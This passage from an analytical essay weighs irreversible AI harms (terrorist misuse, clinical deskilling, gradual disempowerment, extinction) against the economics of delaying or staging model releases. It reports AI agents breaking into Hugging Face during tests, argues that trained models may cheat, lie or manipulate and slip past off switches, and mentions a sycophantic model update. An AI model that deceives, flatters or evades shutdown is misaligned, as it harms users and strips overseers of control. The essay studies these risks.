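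Some evidence suggests that attackers will use closed models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They described using major frontier systems, which are mostly closed, to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and work out how to get motorcycles over defensive trenches. According to the same article, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced workable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked.

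Neither finding refutes the Belfer prediction, since neither involves an attack above the threshold it sets. Casper could also reply that these services were poorly safeguarded. But if every closed model that helps an attacker is judged poorly safeguarded afterwards, no attack could refute the prediction. To test it fairly, somebody would have to define adequate safeguards before the attack.

His broader claim, that something will eventually happen, can't be proved wrong either, because it has no deadline. He does say there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but admits that it is hard to say when an attack will come.

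Other researchers expect AI to change terrorism less dramatically. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Open-weight models are becoming cheap and accessible, so the argument now depends mainly on reliability. Someone building a bomb from a chatbot's instructions has little room for error, and a novice may not recognise a mistake. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects the effect of AI to be cumulative rather than revolutionary, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

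The Boko Haram interviews fit this slower pattern of harm fairly well. AI may already have helped the group kill people, though the interviews can't show how many would have survived without it. Deaths spread over many small attacks are as permanent as deaths in one large attack, but they might never cross a threshold that counts each incident separately.

### Lost skills

Ordinary use of AI can make skills disappear, because skills fade without practice and an AI system that does part of a job removes some of that practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

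In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had begun using AI in colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced.

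The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season. The effect remained after statistical adjustment for known differences, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI.

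The study also didn't measure recovery. The doctors were still using AI for some patients during the later three months, so the results can't show how they would have performed after giving it up.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across. Recording these polyps is quicker than recording adenomas because it needs no laboratory test.

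| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in Poland may fade once doctors stop using the system.

That is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. It did not test the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so they may have had no loss to recover from. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even while they were using it. The trial was also too small to rule out lasting damage. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase,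 one of them only 14. To settle this, researchers would need to find a loss of skill in a group of doctors and then follow the same doctors after removing the AI.

An individual who has lost a skill can often relearn it with time, practice and a teacher, but an institution can lose its teachers too. Suppose a tax office has 100 assessors and replaces ten of them with AI every year. If the office later decides to rebuild its staff, each remaining assessor can train one newcomer a year, and newcomers can start training others the year after, so the number of assessors doubles annually. With 50 left, the office needs one year to get back to 100. With 20 left it needs three years, and with ten left it needs four. The tenth cut does far more damage than the first, although both remove ten people, because it leaves nobody who can teach the job. The office could then still recruit from abroad or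 work from old manuals.

### Power and the gradual loss of influence

A change of power is hard to reverse because the people who could reverse it are often those who gained from it. Sunstein describes a related problem that Stephen Breyer raised as an appeals judge in 1989. Officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have only started, so a study of its harms may arrive too late to change anything. A ruler who has captured the courts and the election commission has a stronger reason to resist reversal than those officials do, and citizens would need the same courts and commission to remove him.

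Rulers have usually depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order. If AI systems did that work, such refusals would constrain rulers less, and a regime could become permanent. This harm is still a forecast. Governments already use AI for surveillance, but nobody has shown that AI has made any regime permanent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people might also lose power without anyone seizing it. Economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes, since they can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over more of the work, firms and states need people less, and people's influence weakens.

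Losses in one area then make losses in another more likely. If most income goes to the owners of AI systems, they can spend more on lobbying and the media, and the resulting laws may favour them further. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any hostile AI system or single transformative advance. Each step might look sensible to the firm or ministry taking it, and somebody could reverse it at the time. As in the tax office, though, each step may leave people with less of what they would need to reverse the earlier ones.

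*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process with a more abrupt end. Small disruptions weaken society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. In its example, AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic necessities. Testing individual models would not reveal this problem, so preventing it would depend largely on managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

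*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption in such scenarios that AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. It argues that AI development depends on the society that is supposed to be declining. Developers need investors, investors expect customers, and customers need incomes. If millions of people lose their jobs, they buy less, and investors may stop funding new data centres. While their votes still count, these people may also vote for politicians who promise to restrict AI. On this view, gradual disempowerment would tend to slow the AI progress that drives it.

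This is a good reply to the claim that the outcome is inevitable, but the interruption might come too late. AI companies might sell mainly to governments, other firms and the rich, and so need ordinary customers less than most industries do. An interruption would also leave existing systems in place, so a tax office that had lost its assessors would still have none if the next model were delayed. Firms have adopted AI slowly so far, which suggests that people still hold most of the influence in question. Gradual disempowerment is still a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves think that society can manage the risk if it acts in time.

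### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Every kind of repair described so far requires people able to carry it out. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to do so. If AI systems took control and could prevent people from switching them off, people would survive but could not regain control. Society can rebuild after many disasters, including some that kill a great number of people, but not after either of these.

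*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines how AI might cause human extinction and why safeguards and attempts at recovery might fail. It warns against treating its scenarios as established forecasts, because many need capabilities that no AI system has shown or social conditions that may never arise.

Paul Christiano is much more worried. He helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano hopes for better odds but thinks the risk would remain very high even with realistic policies. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and will sometimes cheat, lie or manipulate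 people to get them. He thinks the Hugging Face breach unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects this way of thinking about the risk. (People in AI use "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe.) Its writers say they have no special expertise in AI but long experience arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, and they expect the real dangers of AI to look much like older dangers, with fairly ordinary remedies.

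Volition matters less than it seems, and the writers accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. An agent that training has rewarded for getting past obstacles might get past an off switch, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Christiano and his critics disagree more usefully about the two steps missing from the Hugging Face breach. He thinks more capable agents could take them soon, perhaps within a year. If the critics are right, better security and programming would stop agents long before they took those steps.

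There is no record of past takeovers to check his estimate against, and surveys of experts have the same weakness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate a range of AI risks. For the risk that dangerous capabilities cause mass harm, through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunctions, the panel's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophic harm was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval reflects disagreement among the experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction. Many catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild, so the chance of a permanent one should be lower.

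### Repaired for society but not for the person

An institution can completely correct some mistakes in its service, although some of the people those mistakes hurt never recover. Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses one in 50 requests for cancer treatment, and somebody notices after three months and 2,000 requests. The insurer replaces the system the next day, reviews the old refusals and agrees to pay for all 40 treatments. Its service is now as good as before. Some of the 40 patients had slow-growing tumours and lost little by waiting, but others had tumours that spread before the insurer agreed to pay, and the original treatment can no longer help them.

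The answers to the four questions therefore depend on who bears the loss. A regulator might ask how quickly the insurer can correct its system, and a day would seem very fast. But a patient needs to know how soon someone with the authority to overturn the insurer's refusal will review her case. If the case is urgent, a two-day appeal would protect her better than the insurer's ability to replace its software.

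AI may already have caused harm that cannot be repaired. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, the families of two patients who had died accused the American insurer UnitedHealth of relying on a faulty algorithm to cut off nursing care too early. UnitedHealth denied that it used the tool to make coverage decisions. Even if the families won, the money would go to the patients' estates, since the patients are no longer alive to receive the care.

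Caution can also cause irreparable harm. Sunstein points out that both sides of a decision often carry irreversible losses, and that the burden of keeping everyone else's options open may fall on the people least able to bear it. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% without it, a difference of 76 patients per thousand. If a hospital withdrew the system to protect its doctors' skills, some of those patients would go home with an undetected polyp. Most polyps never become cancer, so far fewer than 76 lives would be at stake, but a patient who develops a cancer that the AI would have prevented is harmed as much as a patient whose cancer is missed by a deskilled doctor.

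## When to deploy if the decision cannot be undone

A developer may do permanent harm by releasing a model too early or by holding back one that would have found tumours. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, when they asked whether governments should build on land that nobody could later restore.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea that postponing an irreversible decision can have value. That same year, the French economist Claude Henry considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner could average the possible results of building the road and go ahead if the average was good. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry argued that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.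 The average leaves out the chance that the planner will know more in five years and could use that knowledge if the forest were still standing.

The same reasoning applies to an AI model. Suppose a developer has a new model and two years in which to use it. If the model is safe, each year of deployment is worth 10 to society. If it is harmful, each year costs 30. The chance of harm is 20%, so a year of deployment is worth on average

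0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

The units are arbitrary, and next year counts as much as this year. Suppose also that researchers will know by the end of the first year whether the model is harmful, whatever the developer does.

If the developer publishes the weights now, it can't act on the news that comes later. Society gets an average of 2 each year, so releasing now is worth 2 + 2 = 4.

If the developer waits, society gets nothing in the first year. In the second, the developer deploys the model only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

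If the developer hosts the model now and can withdraw it, society gets 2 in the first year. In the second year, the developer keeps the model running only if it is safe, which is again worth 8 and brings the total to 10.

Being able to withdraw the model therefore adds an option value of 10 − 4 = 6. This equals the 0.2 chance that the model is harmful times the second-year loss of 30 that withdrawal avoids.

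Now suppose researchers can discover the truth only if people use the model. A developer that waits a year learns nothing more, so deploying after the wait is worth only 2. The other two values stay the same, because in both cases people use the model in the first year.

| Decision in the first year | Value if time reveals the truth | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy, with no way to withdraw | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
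| Wait | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Deploy, with the power to withdraw | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

Waiting is twice as good as going ahead with an irreversible release if people will learn the truth about the system over time, but only half as good if they can learn it only by using the system. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay has no benefit if people can't learn anything by waiting.

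Irreversibility alone isn't enough reason to wait either. With a 10% chance of harm, an irreversible release would be worth 12 and waiting at most 9. The two options are worth the same when the chance of harm is one in seven, or about 14%. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that Henry's effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

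Economists also use "option value" in two ways. In the tradition of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, it is the value of learning for somebody who has waited, here 8 − 2 = 6. In work on business investment by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, it is the advantage of waiting over investing at once, here 8 − 4 = 4. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* shows that the second option value is the sum of the value of information and the value of postponement by itself. In the example, the value of information is 6 and the value of postponement is −2, because a year without the model loses 2 on average.

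All of this assumes that the harm stops when the developer withdraws the model. If a harmful model would still cause society a loss of 30 in the second year after its withdrawal, perhaps because leaked medical records are still circulating, then hosting it is worth 2 + 8 − 6 = 4, no better than publishing the weights. Being able to withdraw a release has option value only to the extent that withdrawal prevents further harm.

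### Learning by waiting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) named this "independent learning". *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the same assumption in a model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. After a disaster, the damage in each sector that uses the technology is at least as large as the benefit, and some sectors can't switch back. They suggest schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from classrooms even after everyone can see that pupils are learning less.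 The irreversible part is therefore dependence on the technology, which can arise even if the provider could switch it off.

Society learns from each year that passes without a disaster. If p is the starting chance that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then strike, the chance after t quiet years is

p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

Acemoglu and Lensman set p at 20% and λ at 0.05, so that a disaster would take 20 years on average. The 20% chance falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40.

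A sector should switch to AI when its yearly gain exceeds the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that it couldn't switch back, times what it would then lose. As the chance of a disaster falls, more sectors pass this test, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

In their illustration, the old technology grows by 2% a year and half of the sectors that switch can't go back. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

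The model implies, surprisingly, that people should adopt a better technology more slowly. First, it assumes that damage is proportional to productivity, so a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of the total. Both reasons are weaker if the damage is small compared with the benefits. The second also depends on adding up benefits across generations, even though people who die during the delay get none of the later benefits.

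The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 20% starting chance, for instance, is the median answer from a survey of AI experts on existential risk, doubled to allow for lesser disasters. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the true values are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Acemoglu and Lensman make a stronger case about firms. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the firms that should wait longest may adopt it first. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that does great harm to a democracy. They show that society can gain by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors while the other sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

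### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and replaces it with learning from use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator notices the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so the regulator cannot detect harm without some adoption.

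Gans finds that when adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from use favours adopting faster. This can hold even for a regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good. Suppose the chance of harm in the earlier example is 30% instead of 20%. The first year of deployment then loses 2 on average, but the regulator learns whether the model is safe. Using it in the second year only if it is safe gains 7 on average. Deploying with the power to withdraw is therefore worth 5, compared with 0 for never deploying. Deploying remains the better choice as long as the chance of harm is below 40%.

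If adoption is irreversible, a partial release may be best. For example, if the chance of harm is 20%, two-thirds of the economy might adopt the model in the first year, and everyone else would follow in the second year unless harm had appeared.

| What happens | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| First year, on average | 2/3 × 2 | 1.33 |
| Second year, model safe | 0.8 × 10 | 8.00 |
| Second year, model harmful and somebody noticed | 0.2 × 2/3 × (2/3 × −30) | −2.67 |
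| Second year, model harmful and nobody noticed | 0.2 × 1/3 × −30 | −2.00 |
| Total | | 4.67 |

This is slightly better than releasing the model to everyone at once (4) and much better than waiting (2), so an optimistic regulator should hold back a little. A slightly pessimistic regulator should still release the model to part of the economy. With a 26% chance of harm, each year of deployment loses 0.4 on average, but an irreversible release to just under half of the economy is worth about 1.4 because of what the regulator learns from it.

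Gans compares each case with a world in which nobody can learn anything. A regulator is "optimistic" here if adoption looks worthwhile on current evidence.

| How the regulator learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Learning speeds up adoption | Learning slows an optimist and may speed up a pessimist |
| In the lab | Learning makes no difference to early adoption | Learning slows an optimist and makes no difference to a pessimist |

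Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where the evidence comes from, which depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people attack computer networks, as AISI does, but it is much less likely to discover how a year of flattery affects lonely people. Gans thinks lab tests work well for drugs and building materials but less well for products whose effects depend on how people respond to them. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour later.

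A developer could wait for laboratory tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons before deploying it, but learn through deployment whether it handles customer service poorly. This approach would be convenient because several of the harms that laboratories can test for are also irreparable. It wouldn't work for a gradual loss of human influence, which would be hard to reverse and might become visible only after years of widespread use.

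Preparing for harm also changes the best time to release. If better defences cut the loss in a bad year from 30 to 15, an irreversible release is worth 10 and waiting is still worth 8, so the developer should release now. The ability to withdraw is then worth 3 instead of 6. Gans concludes that where people learn from use, such preparation reduces the need to adopt early to learn.

### A limited test before release

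A developer that can withdraw a model doesn't have to release it to everyone at once. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a regulator who can require a test on a limited number of users, then either approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

The chance that such a test reveals anything is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of users, κ is the number needed for certainty, and α is less than 1. For example, if κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, the chance is 10% with 100 users and 50% with 2,500. The earliest users add the most information, so a small test can be worth running.

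With a 20% chance of harm, the developer in the example should release the model to everyone and be ready to withdraw it, since even the first year is worth 2 on average. With a 30% chance, a full release is worth 5, but a very small test that settled the question would be worth nearly 7 because hardly anyone would suffer the first-year loss. This follows the rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, which is to allow a full release when the expected harm is low enough and otherwise test first.

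They argue that a tax can't replace a limit on the number of users. Developers in their model bear little of the harm to other people and tend to be more optimistic than the regulator. If a developer has to pay for harm after it occurs, an optimistic one expects to pay little and releases the product anyway. If it has to pay in advance, the correct tax depends on its private beliefs, and it can pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is. A limit on users works without anyone knowing what the developer believes.

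But the result is best only when judged by the regulator's own estimate of the danger. If the developer's estimate is right and the regulator's is too high, the same rule will hold back a good product.

Guerreiro and colleagues say that if a release is irreversible, the regulator should simply allow or forbid it. They reach this conclusion by giving no weight to the second period in their model, which leaves out what the regulator could learn from an irreversible release to some people before deciding about the rest. If one region's schools adopt an AI tutor and can't give it up, other regions can still learn from their experience. A partial release of published weights is hardly possible, however, because the first recipients can pass the file to everyone else, so the simple rule fits published weights fairly well.

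When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people doubted that a firm would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. The researchers now cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example of a firm doing so. The example is fair, although the release also gave the selected companies time to strengthen their defences.

### A speed limit

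*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. A technology's level is how far a firm has developed or deployed it, and people learn both as the level rises and as time passes. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, since some side effects appear only after many people have used a product for several years. A large, short trial and a small, long one might both miss these effects.

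In this model the level can never fall. The firm gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly, so it wants to go faster than society would like. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level at each date. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying tax. The regulator raises the cap as good evidence comes in and leaves it unchanged if the evidence is bad.

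Their first theorem is that no system of taxes, subsidies or limits gives society a better worst-case result than the cap the regulator would follow if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. This holds whatever the firm learns in private and however much keener on risk it is than society. The regulator can't guarantee a better result, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the firm does know more, the cap lets it depart from the regulator's plan only by going slower. Since the firm is keener on risk, any news bad enough to slow it would also make society want to slow down.

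The second theorem concerns commitment. A regulator may announce one rule and later prefer another, and firms that expect this will plan for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among rules with the same worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace.

In a rough illustration using the two-thirds release from Gans's model, the regulator caps adoption at two-thirds in the first year and lifts the cap in the second unless harm has appeared. A firm that bears only 10 of the 30 lost in a bad year would prefer to release to everyone immediately, so the cap raises the value to society from 4 to 4.67. If the firm privately discovers that its product is harmful, it will still want to stop to avoid losing 10, and the rule doesn't penalise it for doing so.

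The theorems don't determine how high the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave those questions to democratic debate. A rule that is best in the worst case may also be too cautious in more ordinary cases.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes that the level of a technology never falls, on the grounds that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. That is true of knowledge and nearly true of published weights. But the paper also uses "level" to mean the extent of deployment, which the provider of a hosted model can reduce to zero, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

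Treating the deployment of a hosted model as irreversible can lower its expected value. In the example, a regulator who did so would cap adoption at two-thirds, for an expected value of 4.67, while a full release with the power to withdraw is worth 10. The assumption becomes more accurate as customers come to depend on the model, because a provider may be unwilling to switch off a model that hospitals can't do without. A better rule for hosted models would let the cap fall as well as rise, and would require regular checks on whether customers could still manage if it fell.

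Deploying slowly also allows time to reduce the danger through safety research, new laws or vaccines. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, but does so more slowly the more it is deployed.

Koh and Sanguanmoo are less persuasive about the 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In hindsight, they judge it premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A few quiet years are also weak evidence about rare disasters. On Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, three years without a disaster would lower the chance of one only from 20% to 17.7%. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves warn in their 2024 paper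 that where harms are rare and extreme, the absence of disasters makes people steadily more confident that a technology is safe.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's case for releasing models early depends on learning from their use. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to make later ones safer. Guerreiro and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which Sam Altman says that some long-term risks are probably hard to imagine precisely, and that he believes "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

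The sycophantic update to GPT-4o supports him. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, the public noticed it within days, and the company restored the earlier version. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped, since none of them measured sycophancy.

In that case, the fault was obvious to many users, OpenAI could withdraw the update, and most of the harm stopped when it did. Other cases may lack these features. If an open-weight model helped someone build a biological weapon, the developer would also learn from the model's use but could no longer withdraw it. OpenAI itself ran its worst-case tests on gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

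Learning from one release helps with the next only if the two models are fairly similar. After the large jumps in models' cyber skills in April 2026, experience with earlier models was presumably a poorer guide to what people would do with the new ones. Iterative deployment is safer when capabilities increase only slightly between releases, but a developer can't always tell in advance how large an increase will be.

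Developers can also learn about a product without releasing it. OpenAI learned a good deal about how its agents behave from the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, but the breach did that company considerable harm. Economic models of lab learning usually leave out harm from the tests themselves, which is no longer a safe simplification when an agent under test can reach the internet.

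It also matters who decides when to deploy. A company that has spent $100 million on training needs customers soon, and it doesn't bear most of the harm if the release goes badly. Altman's company has a financial reason to prefer learning about models by releasing them, though he may be right about a particular model.

### What delay costs

Suppose the units in the example are tens of lives. A diagnostic system would save 100 people a year if it is safe and kill 300 a year if it is harmful, and we will know which after a year. On average, waiting saves 80 lives over the two years and an irreversible release now saves 40, so waiting is better. But if the system turns out to be safe, which is 80% likely, 100 people it would have saved will have died in the first year, and their deaths are as irreversible as any the system might have caused.

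A regulator is likely to hear much more about the victims of a bad release than about people who died because a good one was not available, since nobody can say afterwards exactly who those people were. Counting only the first group would make delay look harmless. In this example the best choice is a reversible release, which saves 100 lives on average if the provider can in fact withdraw the system and somebody is monitoring it closely enough to tell when to do so.

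Delay can also cost a careful developer its lead. Suppose that if the developer waits, there is a chance q that a careless rival releases an irreversible model first, with a 40% chance of harm. The rival's release is worth

2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30) = −12

Waiting is then worth 8(1 − q) − 12q, or 8 − 20q. If q is 20%, waiting is worth 4, the same as the careful developer's own irreversible release. If q is higher, waiting is worse than releasing.

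The argument for releasing before a less careful rival assumes that doing so would stop the rival. The history of open-weight models suggests that it often doesn't. DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI released one, even though OpenAI already had customers. If the rival will release anyway, the careful developer's release adds a second risk without removing the first. Companies also have an obvious interest in believing that they are more careful than their rivals. The argument is stronger where the leader would use its lead to build defences or influence the rules.

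*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay sometimes means missing a window of opportunity. It adds that waiting makes sense only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action to become more beneficial. A developer that announces a delay should therefore be able to say what it hopes to learn and by when.

A temporary restriction can become permanent if it prevents people from gathering the evidence that would end it. Suppose that, in the example with a 30% chance of harm, people can only find out whether the AI model is harmful by using it. A regulator that forbids it learns nothing in the first year, so its estimate is still 30% in the second, and it forbids the model again. It could do this for decades, even if the model is safe, and each decision would be correct by its own reasoning. This can't happen in Acemoglu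 and Lensman's theoretical model, because confidence in the technology's safety grows as time passes and every sector eventually adopts it.

Restrictions can also discourage the work that would produce safer alternatives. Gans cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. As Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in 2024, holding up progress for ever would be a tragedy of its own. A regulator can reduce these dangers by permitting small tests while a restriction is in force and by setting a date when it ends unless renewed. An end date without tests would force a new decision but provide little new evidence for it.

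### What the models leave out

These models simplify reversibility. Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or fully irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a chance of being unable to switch back that is the same after a month of use as after ten years. But dependence tends to grow with use, so another year of learning from use may reduce some of the option value that made learning worthwhile.

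Gans's model also assumes that a sign of harm is conclusive. Real signs are often ambiguous, and people whose income depends on a product will dispute them. OpenAI even took users' approval of the sycophantic update as a reason to release it.

Most of the calculations add up gains and losses across society, so a release that makes many people slightly richer and leaves a few paralysed can have a positive total. Compensating the people who are harmed might make that acceptable if their losses are financial, but it can't if they lose something that has no substitute.

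The most serious omission from all four models is a catastrophe after which nobody can learn or act. A disaster in these models may do great harm, but people survive it and make the next decision. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society goes back to the old technology wherever it can after a disaster. The probability distributions that Guerreiro and colleagues use can include extreme harm, but their model always continues to a second period.

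Suppose that, besides its other risks, the model in the example has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in its first year. Being able to withdraw the model would be useless after extinction. If K is the loss from extinction, releasing the hosted model is worth about 10 − 0.01 × K. If researchers could discover the danger during a year's wait, waiting would still be worth about 8. Waiting is better if K is more than 200, which is 20 times the value of one good year. Almost any estimate of the loss from extinction would be far higher.

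Learning from use can't help with such a risk, because people can only look back on years in which the disaster didn't happen. Their evidence would have to come from theory, laboratory tests or smaller accidents with similar causes. If none of these could reveal the danger, waiting would delay the risk without reducing it.

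## Defining AI safety as the prevention of irreversible outcomes

People can recover from most of an AI system's mistakes if they can still correct the system and repair what it did. Some researchers therefore want to define safety by whether people keep those abilities. A 2018 version of this idea builds the aim into a machine's objective by penalizing the machine for closing off options. A 2026 version leaves the objective unchanged and restricts what institutions let AI systems decide.

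### A penalty for closing off options

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Its designers choose what earns reward, and they can easily forget something. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box quickly across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. If it breaks the vase, the designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the vase will still be broken.

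Nobody can list everything a robot should leave intact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty instead, based on how many situations the agent could have reached but no longer can:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

A state is a complete description of the agent's world, such as the position of every object in a room. Here s is the current state and b is the baseline state it is compared with. S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of them, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is a number between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if there is no route. If the number of steps depends on chance, R is the expected value of γᴺ. If γ is exactly 1, R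 depends only on whether a route exists. The "max" makes the sum count lost options but not new ones.

At each step, the agent receives r − β × d, where r is its reward for the task, d is the penalty, and β is the penalty's weight. A strict ban on irreversible actions would be simpler, but it would prevent the agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs.

Suppose an agent has to reach the square where a box stands. It can push the box but not pull it.

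| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | Box | Agent | |
| Bottom row | | | | |

The agent earns 50 points for reaching the square and loses 1 for each move. If it steps left, it arrives in one move but pushes the box into the corner. It can never get the box out, because it would have to stand where the wall is to push it. If the agent goes down, left, left, up and right, it arrives in five moves and pushes the box to column 3. From there it could still walk round and push the box back.

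The box can't leave the top row, so it has four possible positions, and the agent has seven for each of them, which makes 28 states. With the box in the corner, only seven remain reachable. The table uses γ = 1 and β = 10, with states counted as though the agent could keep moving after it arrives.

| Route | Reward for the task | States still reachable | Penalty d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 49 | 7 of 28 | 21/28 = 0.75 | 49 − 7.5 = 41.5 |
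| Go round and push it right | 45 | 28 of 28 | 0 | 45 |

The agent takes the longer route, although nobody told it anything about corners. With β below about 5.3, it would take the shorter one.

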